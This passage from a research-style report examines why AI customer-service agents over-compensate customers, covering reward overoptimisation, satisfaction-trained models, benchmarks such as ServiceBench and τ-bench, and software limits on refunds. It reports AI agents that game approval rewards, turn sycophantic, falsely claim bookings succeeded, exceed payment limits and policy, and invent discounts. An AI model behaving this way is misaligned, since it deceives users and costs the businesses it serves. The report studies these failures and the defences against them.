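where β is a fixed sum and α is the bonus rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care at all is worthless, and that the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If α is zero, he will divide his time as the homeowner asks. If α is positive, an hour spent on speed earns money and an hour spent on care does not, so he stops taking care and the job loses all its value. The homeowner does best to pay a fixed sum with no bonus, even though she wants the work to finish on time and can measure whether it does.

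For a service agent, satisfying customers is the measured task and being careful with the company's money is the neglected one. The comparison is loose, because giving a refund doesn't use up attention the agent could have used elsewhere. The theory's example of piece-rate workers fits better. They may wear out shared machines, since output earns them money and the damage costs them nothing. An agent rewarded for satisfaction can overuse a refund budget in the same way. The theory's extreme conclusion, that there should be no bonus at all, depends on the neglected task being indispensable. A shop can survive overpaying by a few dollars a case, so the theory supports weakening the reward for satisfaction more than removing it.

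A more important difference is that Holmstrom and Milgrom were explaining what to do when an employer cannot measure part of the work, whereas a company knows exactly what it refunds. Developers can add that cost to the reward whenever they choose. The value of a satisfied customer is much harder to measure. The 1991 article gives customers' satisfaction and loyalty as an example of something impossible to measure, with sales as the measure employers pay for instead, though surveys have since made satisfaction easy to score.

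Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest two remedies. Where performance is hard to judge, employers can partly replace incentives with restrictions on what workers may do. They can also divide jobs so that one person has the tasks that are easy to measure and another has the rest. A company could apply the second remedy by training one system on ratings to talk to customers and having a separate one decide on payments. The agent's words and actions may then fail to match, as Meituan found when it ran separate models.

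*Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (Fay and Kozehgaran, 2025) applies this kind of model to customer surveys. An employee can put effort into things the customer notices immediately, such as friendliness, or into "credence quality", which the customer can't judge until much later, if at all, such as the quality of a brake repair. The survey covers only what the customer notices immediately. In some cases even a free survey fails to raise profit, for instance when employees already care about doing good work. But surveys often raise profit in the model, especially where satisfied customers bring in a lot of future profit, so the paper doesn't support giving up on ratings. The model also doesn't include refunds. The costs of raising satisfaction are monitoring employees and paying them for extra effort, and the company takes both into account.

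Human staff have found easier ways to raise a score. The consulting firm EY reports that employees at one major retailer scanned the survey codes on receipts and filled in the surveys themselves. Another company set up a team to catch such fraud. EY has also seen agents send surveys only to customers they expected to be happy. It doesn't name the companies or say how common these practices are.

Sweethearting, in which employees give customers free or discounted goods without permission, is closer to over-refunding. *Service Sweethearting*, a marketing study, surveyed 171 service employees and 610 of their customers. The practice raised the firms' scores for satisfaction, loyalty and word of mouth by as much as 9%. According to Michigan State University, where one of the researchers worked, the study found that nearly 70% of American service employees give things away.

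The gain in scores came entirely through customers' satisfaction with the employee who did them the favour. A manager reading the survey would see a more loyal customer, but the company might lose much of that loyalty if the employee left. Sweethearts are usually trying to please a friend and an AI service agent is not, so the 9% is weak evidence of how far refunds from a chatbot would raise a score. The result still shows that unauthorised generosity can look like good service in the measures a company normally checks.

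### Goodhart's law and refunds

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to control it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. All four can affect refunds, often at the same time.

The mildest is *regressional*. A rating reflects the quality of the settlement plus noise, such as the customer's mood, so a developer who keeps only the top-rated conversations also selects for cheerful customers. Those conversations are still better than average, but by less than their ratings suggest.

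In the *extremal* form, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in unusual ones. Higher ratings might go with higher profit in a company's records because its human agents rarely gave more than $5 in compensation. The company can't reliably use those records to predict the results of an agent that refunds every order.

The *causal* form arises when someone changes the measure without changing what it used to reflect. Customers whose problems are solved may give high ratings and also stay with the company. A voucher can raise the rating without solving the problem, and the high rating then no longer predicts that the customer will stay.

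The *adversarial* form involves people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward. Customers can respond to refunds in a similar way, and their behaviour then enters the training data. Someone who invents a missing item and gets her money back will probably give a 5, just as an honest customer would, so the rating doesn't help the agent tell them apart. The agent's generosity can also lead customers to expect refunds, which changes their ratings. If they give the apology in the table only a 2 and the credit only a 3, but still give refunds a 5, the credit's advantage falls from −0.3 to −0.6. Training then pushes the agent away from the credit about twice as hard, which makes the agent more generous still.

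### How far to optimise

Training on an imperfect reward often helps at first and does harm later. The late-order example shows how this could happen with refunds. Suppose an agent starts by apologising in 90% of cases, giving a credit in 9.9% and refunding in 0.1%. Each round of training doubles the odds of a credit relative to an apology, and the odds of a refund relative to a credit. Let v be $100, which makes the credit the best response.

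| Rounds of training | Apology | Credit | Refund | Satisfied customers | Gain per case, compared with always apologising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 61% | $0.49 |
| 2 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 63% | $1.39 |
| 4 | 33% | 58% | 9% | 68% | $1.96 |
| 6 | 8% | 56% | 36% | 73% | −$0.82 |
| 8 | 1% | 28% | 71% | 77% | −$5.76 |

For the first four rounds, the agent mostly learns to give worthwhile credits, and the company gains. After that, refunds replace the credits and the gain becomes a loss. Satisfaction rises throughout, so developers would see no reason in the score to stop training.

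Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar curve in language models trained against a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

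The researchers fitted formulas to the large model's score, R. They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting behaviour by d, the square root of a standard statistical distance called KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest, the formula was

R = d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning it was

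R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the score improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β, and further optimisation makes the answers worse. Larger reward models and more data improved the results. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings. They also noted that noise alone cannot explain the fall, because simple random errors in the reward model would make the true score rise more slowly than the predicted one but would not make it turn down.

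*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs when a language model is trained directly on people's preferences, even without a separate reward model. Nearly the same formula fitted these results as the earlier ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

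√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further movement risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted the results closely.

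More data helps less with refunds than it does in these experiments, where the reward model predicts a judgement that is correct by definition and its errors shrink as data accumulates. A company that collects a million more satisfaction ratings will predict satisfaction better, but the ratings still won't measure what the refunds cost the company. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, judges reward hacking by whether a response's true value matches its predicted reward. By that standard, an agent can hack a satisfaction reward even when the reward predicts every customer's rating perfectly.

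### Evidence from models trained on approval

The booking assistant was one of four settings in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. In the others, a chatbot discussed users' personal problems, advised them about risky choices and answered political questions. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and generated 128,000 opening situations. Other language models played the users and provided the feedback. Each round of training made replies that got good feedback more likely, and the updated model produced the conversations for the next round.

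Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who said they wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence, and agreeing with political opinions however extreme. When only 2% of users in the personal-problems setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A service agent could similarly learn to save its refunds for customers whose wording suggests a bad rating is coming, and the average payout might then look normal.

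Williams and colleagues tried several remedies, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training material. Having another model remove harmful conversations worked better and stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change.

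These models were small by today's standards, although the researchers saw the same pattern in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. No real users took part, and the researchers deliberately chose settings where bad behaviour could earn good feedback. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce, not how often it does so in practice. None of the settings involved compensation.

On 28 April 2025, three days after it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early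 assessment, and because it had changed several things at once, the sycophancy cannot be attributed to the ratings alone.

OpenAI released the update largely because the small group of users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Its release process had no test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI had relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to decide whether it was ready. A company that trains a customer service agent on CSAT and also compares versions on CSAT would be just as likely to miss an increase in refunds. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

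Meta's experiment with heart reactions is more controlled because it compared three versions of the chatbot on live traffic, each with at least a million prompts. The needless goodbyes were most noticeable in the version with the heaviest heart reward, and Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the version trained without that reward.

More recent studies, reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), disagree about how much of a model's sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. An analysis of preference data released by Anthropic found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Another study, of 17 models, found that training on preferences increased sycophancy. But one group found sycophancy in models that had received only basic training on text, although a later check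 on OpenAI's models did not reproduce this result. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that most of the evidence is observational and often cannot show whether the learned reward, the training method or a combination is responsible.

### Other reasons an agent may be generous

The dispute over sycophancy has a parallel in customer service, because an agent can overcompensate customers without any training on satisfaction scores. General-purpose models are rewarded in training for helpful answers, and they can treat an upset customer's demand for money as another request to help with. In simulated disputes, Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Meituan found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they had not trained for the job, issued vouchers in about 70% of dialogues, well above their limit of 30%.

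Excess compensation may also come from imitation, because an agent trained on the work of lenient human agents will tend to be lenient too. Gao, Zhang and colleagues say that agents trained this way copy "premature concessions". They trained two models on about 2,000 good conversations and tested them on the harder set of disputes. The larger model's voucher rate rose from 38% to 45%, which fits their claim, but the smaller one's fell from 78% to 42%. Imitation moves an agent towards the habits in its examples, so it can also make a very generous agent stricter.

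The same experiment offers a rare direct test of adding customer satisfaction to the reward, and it doesn't show the expected increase in vouchers. The smaller model gave vouchers in 41.2% of dialogues when the researchers rewarded only good conduct at each turn, and in 38.8% when they also rewarded satisfaction, still without a cost penalty. Gao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the second rate, which was over the limit, to the agent buying satisfaction with compensation, but the rate was at least as high without the satisfaction reward.

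Vouchers may have done little to raise these customers' ratings, which would have left training little to reinforce. The researchers gave the customers four kinds of demands and describe only one as open to incentives. The conduct reward also covered compliance with business rules, which may have limited vouchers in both runs. Either explanation would fit the theory, but given this result, the evidence for sycophancy and other approval-seeking is currently stronger than the evidence that satisfaction rewards increase compensation.

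Developers can identify the source of excess compensation by recording the agent's concessions on the same set of complaints before and after each stage of training. A high rate at the start points to the general-purpose model or its instructions. A jump after imitation points to the example conversations, and a steady rise during reinforcement learning points to the reward. The remedy depends on the source, because removing satisfaction from the reward will not correct leniency that the agent copied from human staff.

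## How much AI agents give away

The most detailed figures on what AI agents offer unhappy customers come from ServiceBench, the laboratory test in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* It contains 2,500 complaint scenarios from airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery companies. The researchers started with public complaints to brands such as Delta, McDonald's and Uber on the social network X. Short posts rarely contain enough detail for a whole conversation, so the researchers generated a fuller story for each complaint, added a matching company record, and edited the results by hand.

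In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5 plays the customer. It has the whole story but reveals it gradually, in messages of at most 50 words, and what it reveals depends on how the agent responds. The conversation ends when the customer accepts the outcome or gives up. The agent, another language model, sees a summary of the complaint and the company's record. It can offer a refund of up to the price paid, compensation for a loss, or up to $200 in goodwill vouchers or credit. It is instructed to start with a low offer and use the smallest remedy that is sufficient.

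GPT-5 then scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on distributive, procedural and interactional fairness. It ranked 200 test conversations much as human raters did, with correlations of about 0.8. Another model records the highest amount of goodwill the agent offered, excluding refunds and compensation. The table shows the average for each of the seven tested models across the five industries.

| Model | Goodwill offered per case | Fairness score | Customers who accepted the outcome |
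|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | $58 | 3.10 | 89% |
| GPT-5 | $48 | 3.58 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | $44 | 2.96 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $41 | 3.65 | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | $39 | 2.43 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $38 | 2.75 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $13 | 2.54 | 76% |

Offering more goodwill did not reliably make customers more likely to accept the outcome. GPT-4o offered more than three times as much as Llama 3.3 70B, but customers accepted the outcome almost equally often. GPT-4o mini also offered about three times as much as Llama, but its customers accepted the outcome far less often. Llama may have relied more on refunds, which the table leaves out, but its low figure shows that not all language models give goodwill freely.

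Most of the models adjusted their offers to the case. GPT-5 offered 4.5 times as much in airline and hotel complaints as in restaurant and retail ones, where customers usually have less money at stake. Offers varied less with the seriousness of the complaint. GPT-5's average offer rose from about $42 for the mildest complaints to about $60 for the most serious, and Qwen3-32B's rose from about $50 to $70, so both models still offered about 70% as much for the mildest complaints as for the most serious.

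DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher on fairness than GPT-5 while offering 15.2% less goodwill. This is some evidence that good complaint handling doesn't require the largest payments, but both differences depended on the test setup. When four other models judged the same conversations, all four scored GPT-5 slightly higher. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the customer, GPT-5 offered an average of $36 in goodwill and DeepSeek-V4-Pro offered $44, although Qwen3-32B remained the most generous model and Llama the least. A company that tests two similar agents on one simulated customer could therefore be wrong about which one offers less goodwill.

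It is harder to say whether any of these amounts is too high. The researchers did not test human agents, who might have offered more, and the scenarios do not include any real company's full policy. The simulated customers make no later purchases, so nobody can check whether $48 of goodwill would have earned back its cost. The researchers also had not trained any of the seven models on satisfaction ratings. The models' developers had trained them to give answers that people like, but this test cannot separate the effect of that training from other influences on the models.

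### Offers in the first reply

The researchers also measured how soon three of the agents offered goodwill. They split each customer's story into separate facts and counted how many the customer had mentioned before the first offer.

| Model | First offer in the opening reply | In the second reply | Later | Never | Facts the customer had mentioned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 5% | 1% | 2% | 19% |
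| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 17% | 8% | 12% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 48% | 9% | 12% | 26% |

Qwen3-32B almost always offered goodwill in its first reply, when the customer had given about a fifth of the story, though it also had the complaint summary and the company's record. The researchers call this behaviour "premature goodwill commitment" and argue that agents use it as an easy way to close a complaint.

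Naseem and colleagues found that people respond well to prompt, modest offers of compensation, so an early offer isn't always a mistake. It becomes a problem when the agent makes the offer and then ignores the customer's other concerns. In one ServiceBench dialogue, a hotel guest had to change rooms at 1 a.m. because her shower would not turn off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave her a $169 refund and a $100 credit in its first reply. When she then asked why maintenance had been unable to fix the shower, the agent confirmed the two payments and said goodbye without answering.

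When the researchers gave agents the whole story at the start, goodwill offers rose moderately. Fairness scores also rose on all three scales, and the agents responded with more empathy. If agents had been overpaying because they knew too little, their offers should have fallen. The early offers were hasty, but this result gives no reason to think they were larger than the facts justified. Alternatively, a full account of someone's ruined holiday may make an agent more generous than it should be.

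The customers' manner also affected how the agents behaved. The researchers gave the customers four styles, combining assertive or passive behaviour with a warm or cold tone. Passive customers tended to get passive agents that did little to move the case forward. With highly aggressive customers, the agents often gave in too easily and lost track of a sensible solution. Even the cold, assertive customers had instructions to keep their messages controlled, so a furious real customer might put more pressure on an agent.

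In one dialogue with Qwen3-32B, a customer had paid $399 for an airline lounge membership that turned out not to cover her trip. The agent offered her $50, then $200 when she objected. After she mentioned disputing the charge with her bank, it offered $300, above its $200 limit. When she asked for the full $399, it went back down to $200, and she left to dispute the charge and complain to the regulator. The agent had already conceded that the membership's restrictions seemed unclear at the time of sale, so she may have been entitled to a refund. If so, the agent should have settled what the company owed her instead of negotiating a goodwill payment.

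Written procedures helped the agents handle complaints better but did not consistently reduce the compensation they offered. Fairness scores rose for all four of the models given step-by-step guidance. Average goodwill changed little for GPT-5 ($54 to $53), fell for DeepSeek-V4-Pro ($49 to $46), and rose for Qwen3-32B ($71 to $75). Llama's offers nearly doubled, from $11 to $20, but it had probably been giving too little, since its fairness score also rose, from 2.41 to 2.84. Having a model criticise and revise its own replies lowered fairness scores and sometimes increased goodwill.

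### Training an agent to offer less

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model whose average offers were initially higher than those of any model in the main test. They first trained it to imitate the 5,125 screened examples. The resulting model then wrote five possible replies at each selected point in other conversations. From these, the researchers picked 1,018 pairs of a better and a worse reply to target weaknesses such as premature offers. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the better reply in each pair. They tested the results on scenarios not used in training.

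| Model | Goodwill offered per case | Fairness score | Customers who accepted the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | $86.25 | 2.95 | 79% |
| After imitation | $51.05 | 3.47 | 91% |
| After both stages | $44.59 | 3.58 | 96% |
| GPT-5, for comparison | $57.95 | 3.44 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for comparison | $57.40 | 3.47 | 79% |

Average goodwill fell by 48% while fairness and acceptance both rose. The original model therefore offered far more than its results required, at least with these simulated customers. This is the best evidence of waste in ServiceBench because it compares the model with itself.

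The cause of the saving is less clear. About five-sixths of it came from the imitation stage, which used examples from the seven models in the main test. Those models all offered much less on average than Qwen3-8B, so copying them would probably have cut its offers even if nobody had tried to reduce them. The second stage did target premature offers and saved another $6.46 per case. The overall score rose in that stage, but the score for distributive fairness, which covers what the customer gets, slipped from 3.68 to 3.60.

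The fairness score also differs from a satisfaction score because the judge had instructions not to mark an agent down for refusing excessive demands, while a real customer can give a 1 for that. The researchers used fairness scores to select the training conversations, so the model may partly have learned to produce what the judge scores highly. The experiment shows that developers can train restraint into a small model with a few thousand well-chosen examples, but not how the model would have behaved if trained on customers' ratings.

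### A shop that ran at a loss

ServiceBench's agents only made offers in simulated conversations. In 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small real business in an experiment called Project Vend. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment, and the safety testing company Andon Labs restocked it. The agent had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

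The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into issuing many discount codes, and it let other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, the agent agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

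Anthropic speculated that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it "far too willing to immediately accede to user requests". That explanation fits the discounts, and it would also apply to a service agent that was never trained on satisfaction scores. But Anthropic did not test it, for instance by running the same shop with a version of the model that had less of that training.

Generosity also explains only some of the losses. The largest drop in the shop's value came from metal cubes that the agent priced below cost because it hadn't researched what they were worth. It missed a profit, without benefiting the customer, when it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. The customers were unusual too, because they were Anthropic staff who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, and the model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is now old. The experiment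 is therefore better evidence that an agent told to make a profit may still give things away than of how much current models would lose.

### An 80% discount

A more extreme example of persuasion comes from a British shop owner, who wrote on Reddit in February 2026 that a customer had talked the shop's chatbot into a 25% discount and then bargained it up to 80%. The customer placed an order worth more than £8,000, as Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* recounts. The owner expected to lose thousands of pounds on materials alone and tried to cancel, but the customer threatened to go to small claims court.

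A British shop's chatbot had worked for more than six months and was only meant to answer questions. According to a Russian account, Championat's *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%*, a customer spent an hour on it. He asked it to show how well it could calculate percentages, then asked about discounts on an imaginary order, and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot then made up a discount code.

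The discount code did not exist in the shop's system, so the checkout rejected it. Hinojosa reports in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the customer paid a deposit instead and wrote the code in the order comments. The owner eventually refunded the deposit and cancelled the order, so the discount caused the shop trouble but apparently no loss on the goods. The only source for the story is an anonymous post. If it is true, it shows that a persistent customer can get a chatbot to promise a discount it has no power to grant, but nothing in it suggests that ratings influenced the chatbot.

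### Refunds that followed a good review

The one reported real case that links excess refunds to customer approval comes from Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, whose account CNBC published in March 2026. In her account, a customer service agent approved a refund and the customer then left a positive review. The agent then began granting other refunds that company policy did not allow. According to the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV, the agent had started optimising for reviews instead of following the refund rules.

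Retellings differ on whose agent it was. Digital Today, a Korean outlet, attributes the story to Viswesan, and Știrile ProTV writes that IBM "discovered" the agent. Neither report shows that IBM owned it, since IBM could have found the problem at a client. Știrile ProTV also doesn't say how many refunds the agent gave, how large they were or how long the behaviour lasted.

The most important missing detail is how the review reached the agent. Posting a review online doesn't by itself change a language model. The company would have had to retrain the model on reviews, store them in the agent's memory, or put them in its instructions. The repair would be different in each case. If the company had retrained the model, it might need to do so again, but if it had stored reviews in memory, it could delete a few notes.

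The review may not have been the cause. An agent with a memory can treat an earlier refund as a precedent, whether or not the customer was pleased. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents with memories, covers this risk with a scenario in which an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for their delivery. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare the agent's behavior after refunds that brought good reviews with its behavior after refunds that brought none.

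Experiments make the reported explanation credible. Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their simulated agent with a memory. They also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a record of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request for which the previously successful action was wrong. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the action that had scored well, against the interests of the user or the business.

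The researchers designed these cases as traps, and many had nothing to do with refunds, so 60% is not an estimate of how often service agents overpay. But the result suggests that a capable model may show the behaviour in the IBM story without special training if it can read its own past ratings.

### Which evidence points to satisfaction scores

An agent can be generous without overpaying, and it can overpay for reasons unrelated to satisfaction scores. The table therefore sorts the evidence by whether the agent overpaid and whether satisfaction scores played a part. It includes the food-delivery disputes in which GPT-4.1 far exceeded the researchers' limit on vouchers.

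| Evidence | Was the agent generous? | Was it excessive? | Did a satisfaction target cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models in ServiceBench | Mostly, but Llama 3.3 70B offered little | Unclear | Not tested |
| Qwen3-8B before training | Yes | Probably, since about half as much goodwill got better results | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 in food-delivery disputes | Yes | Yes, by the researchers' limit | No, they had not trained it for the job |
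| Project Vend | Yes | Yes, since it gave stock away in a shop meant to make a profit | No, Anthropic suspects training for helpfulness |
| 80% discount | Yes, in what it promised | Yes, by the owner's account | No sign of it |
| IBM case | Yes | Yes, by company policy | Reportedly, through reviews |
| Simulated agent with a memory | Yes | Yes, the first refund was unreasonable | Plausibly, through remembered ratings |

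The third column uses several standards of excess, but not the break-even rule, which requires records of customers' later purchases that none of these sources has. Following company policy doesn't guarantee that a refund breaks even, and a refund outside policy can still pay for itself if it keeps a valuable customer. The free tungsten cube comes closest to a clear loss, because a shop in Anthropic's own office had little reason to spend money on customer loyalty.

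Only the last two rows connect excess refunds to customers' approval. In the simulation, the agent received the ratings through its memory while it was working. In the IBM case, how approval reached the agent is unknown. Neither case is a controlled test of training on satisfaction scores. The food-delivery study did run such a test, and the voucher rate did not rise when the researchers added satisfaction to the reward.

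A more decisive experiment would train two copies of the same agent, one with a satisfaction reward and one without, on customers whose ratings respond to money roughly as real customers' ratings do. It would also need to count every refund, credit and promise, because ServiceBench's goodwill figure would miss compensation that an agent had shifted from vouchers to refunds.

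## Limits on what an agent may grant or promise

A company can stop an agent from overpaying without knowing why it overpays. The most direct way is to restrict its action space, the set of actions it can technically take. If the payment software pays only amounts it has calculated itself, it matters little whether the agent learned to overpay from ratings, from lenient staff or from general training in helpfulness.

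### One refund request

Suppose a customer writes that a mug in her $48 order arrived broken and asks for all her money back. In a loosely built system, the refund tool has a field for the amount, and the agent can enter 48. In a constrained one, the tool accepts only an order number, an item and a reason from a fixed list. The agent sends the order number, the mug and "damaged", and ordinary software does the rest:

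1. It checks that the customer has logged in and that the order is hers.
2. It checks that the parcel arrived, that she complained within the 30 days the shop allows, and that the shop has not already refunded the mug.
3. It looks up what she paid for the mug, which was $18 after a discount.
4. It counts her earlier damage claims.

The customer has made no earlier claims, so the software pays $18 to the card she used. If she had complained after two months, the software would have refused and told the service agent why. If this had been her fourth broken item since spring, the software would have passed the case to a human agent. The service agent never chooses the amount, so she cannot persuade it to give her $48.

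The rules that limit an agent's actions can be short. *τ²-bench*, a standard test of service agents, includes a policy for an online shop, and *LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses that policy in 17 rules and 97 lines of code. They include requirements that the customer own the order, that the agent read the order's status before changing anything, and that a cancellation have an allowed reason.

Software can also help an agent correct itself. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate record of everything the agent has looked up, because agents often find the right facts and later act on wrong ones. Before any action that changes an account, code compares the action with that record. The code can allow the action, block it, or send it back to the agent with the rule it broke. For example, if the agent tries to refund a card that isn't in the record, the code sends the request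 back, and the agent can look up the right card.

The shop's records show the order, the price and the delivery, but the shop has only the customer's word that the mug is broken. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, never from the agent's claims. This prevents the agent from inventing a customer's consent, but the system could still accept a false report of a broken mug. To check such a report, the company needs a photo, the returned item or the customer's claim history.

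### Rules written only in the prompt

The alternative is to leave the refund tool unrestricted and put the same rules in the prompt, the instructions a model reads before the conversation starts. The agent then follows company policy only as reliably as it follows instructions.

The τ-bench family of tests measures how reliable that is. Each task gives the agent a simulated customer, a written policy, a database and tools to change it. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT 5.4 four times on every airline, retail and telecom task with only the written policy to restrain it. *𝜏-knowledge*, from Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, adds a banking test and reports results for GPT-5.5.

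| Test | Model | Tasks passed on a single attempt | Tasks passed on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT 5.4 | 64% | 46% |
| Retail | GPT 5.4 | 80% | 60% |
| Telecom | GPT 5.4 | 38% | 19% |
| Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37% | 21% |

The banking policy is spread over 698 documents, and the average task draws on about 19 of them, so it is probably closer to a large company's manuals than to a single page of rules. Some agents also did what the customer needed and then added helpful extras nobody had requested. Scores have since improved. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* puts the best model, Qwen3.8 Max, at 51.3%. The highest airline score in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* ranking was 80.0% in late November 2026.

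These percentages depend heavily on the test setup. Uddin and colleagues measured 91% on telecom for another model, Kimi K2.5, with a different simulated customer. *J-tau* (2026) reports that some τ-bench tasks are unsolvable or have no single right answer, so even a perfect agent would fall short of 100%. An agent can also fail a task without granting the customer anything it shouldn't, for instance by miscalculating a total.

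The tasks most relevant to excess compensation are those where the agent should refuse. On the airline test, GPT 5.4 handled these tasks correctly in 87% of attempts, but it got all four attempts right on only 75% of them. A customer who opened a new chat after each refusal might therefore get a different answer in about a quarter of these cases. OpenRouter describes how an older model, GPT-4o mini, cancelled a non-cancellable booking and promised a $208 refund in one run, but correctly refused the same request in another.

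Enforcing the rules in software greatly reduced policy violations in tests. Yu and colleagues wrote a program that turns a written policy into automatic checks, using a small language model to extract the rules. Without the checks, 234 of the agent's 353 account-changing actions on the airline test broke the policy (66.3%). With them, only 3 of 116 did (2.6%). The number of permitted actions hardly changed, from 119 to 113, so the checks mostly removed forbidden ones. On the retail test, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Many of the original violations were failures to get the customer's confirmation properly, so the checks prevented many procedural mistakes as well as undeserved benefits. On a more lenient reading of the confirmation rule, the airline violation rate without the checks was 36.8%.

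### Caps, budgets and approvals

Eligibility checks work best for entitlements, because the company's terms specify what it owes. Goodwill compensation has no correct amount for software to look up, so companies limit it in other ways.

| Limit | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | No payment above $20 | Any number of customers can receive $20 |
| Cap per customer over time | At most $40 in 90 days | One person can open several accounts |
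| Total budget | At most $30,000 a day | Later customers may get nothing |
| Approval threshold | A person approves anything above $50 | Requests for $49 need no approval |
| Credit before cash | A refund only after the customer declines a credit | Customers learn to decline the credit |

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the evidence for caps. The researchers work for Skilder, which makes software for limiting agents, and they tested a simulated version of it. In the test, a customer demanded an immediate $1,200 refund, which the agent should have referred to someone senior. With no software limit and only hints in the tool descriptions, the agents paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. When software capped each payment at $500, no payment exceeded the cap, but in nine trials the agent gave the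 customer a $500 partial refund that she had not agreed to accept. The cap limited the damage but did not improve the agent's judgement. The total paid on each order also needs a cap, because an agent could otherwise pay $500 twice.

The same researchers tested a rule for compensation after a service outage. The agent had to offer a free 30-day extension, then a 50% service credit, and could pay a refund only if the customer declined both. All the agents could read this policy. Without software to enforce the order, they paid refunds too early in 9, 18 and 5 of 30 trials, depending on how the researchers organised the tools. In the two setups with enforcement, they never did. This kind of rule is suitable only for goodwill compensation. If the law or the company's terms entitle a customer to cash, making her refuse a credit first delays money she is owed.

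A cap per payment doesn't limit total spending. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 chats a day and gives a $20 concession in 30% of them. The daily cost is

10,000 × 0.30 × $20 = $60,000

or about $22 million a year, and no payment ever exceeds a $20 cap. Halving the cap to $10 saves $30,000 a day only if the agent keeps giving concessions at the same rate. If it starts giving them in 60% of chats, the company is back at $60,000. A cap per customer doesn't help here either if each day's 3,000 payments go to different people. It is more useful against customers who keep coming back with new complaints.

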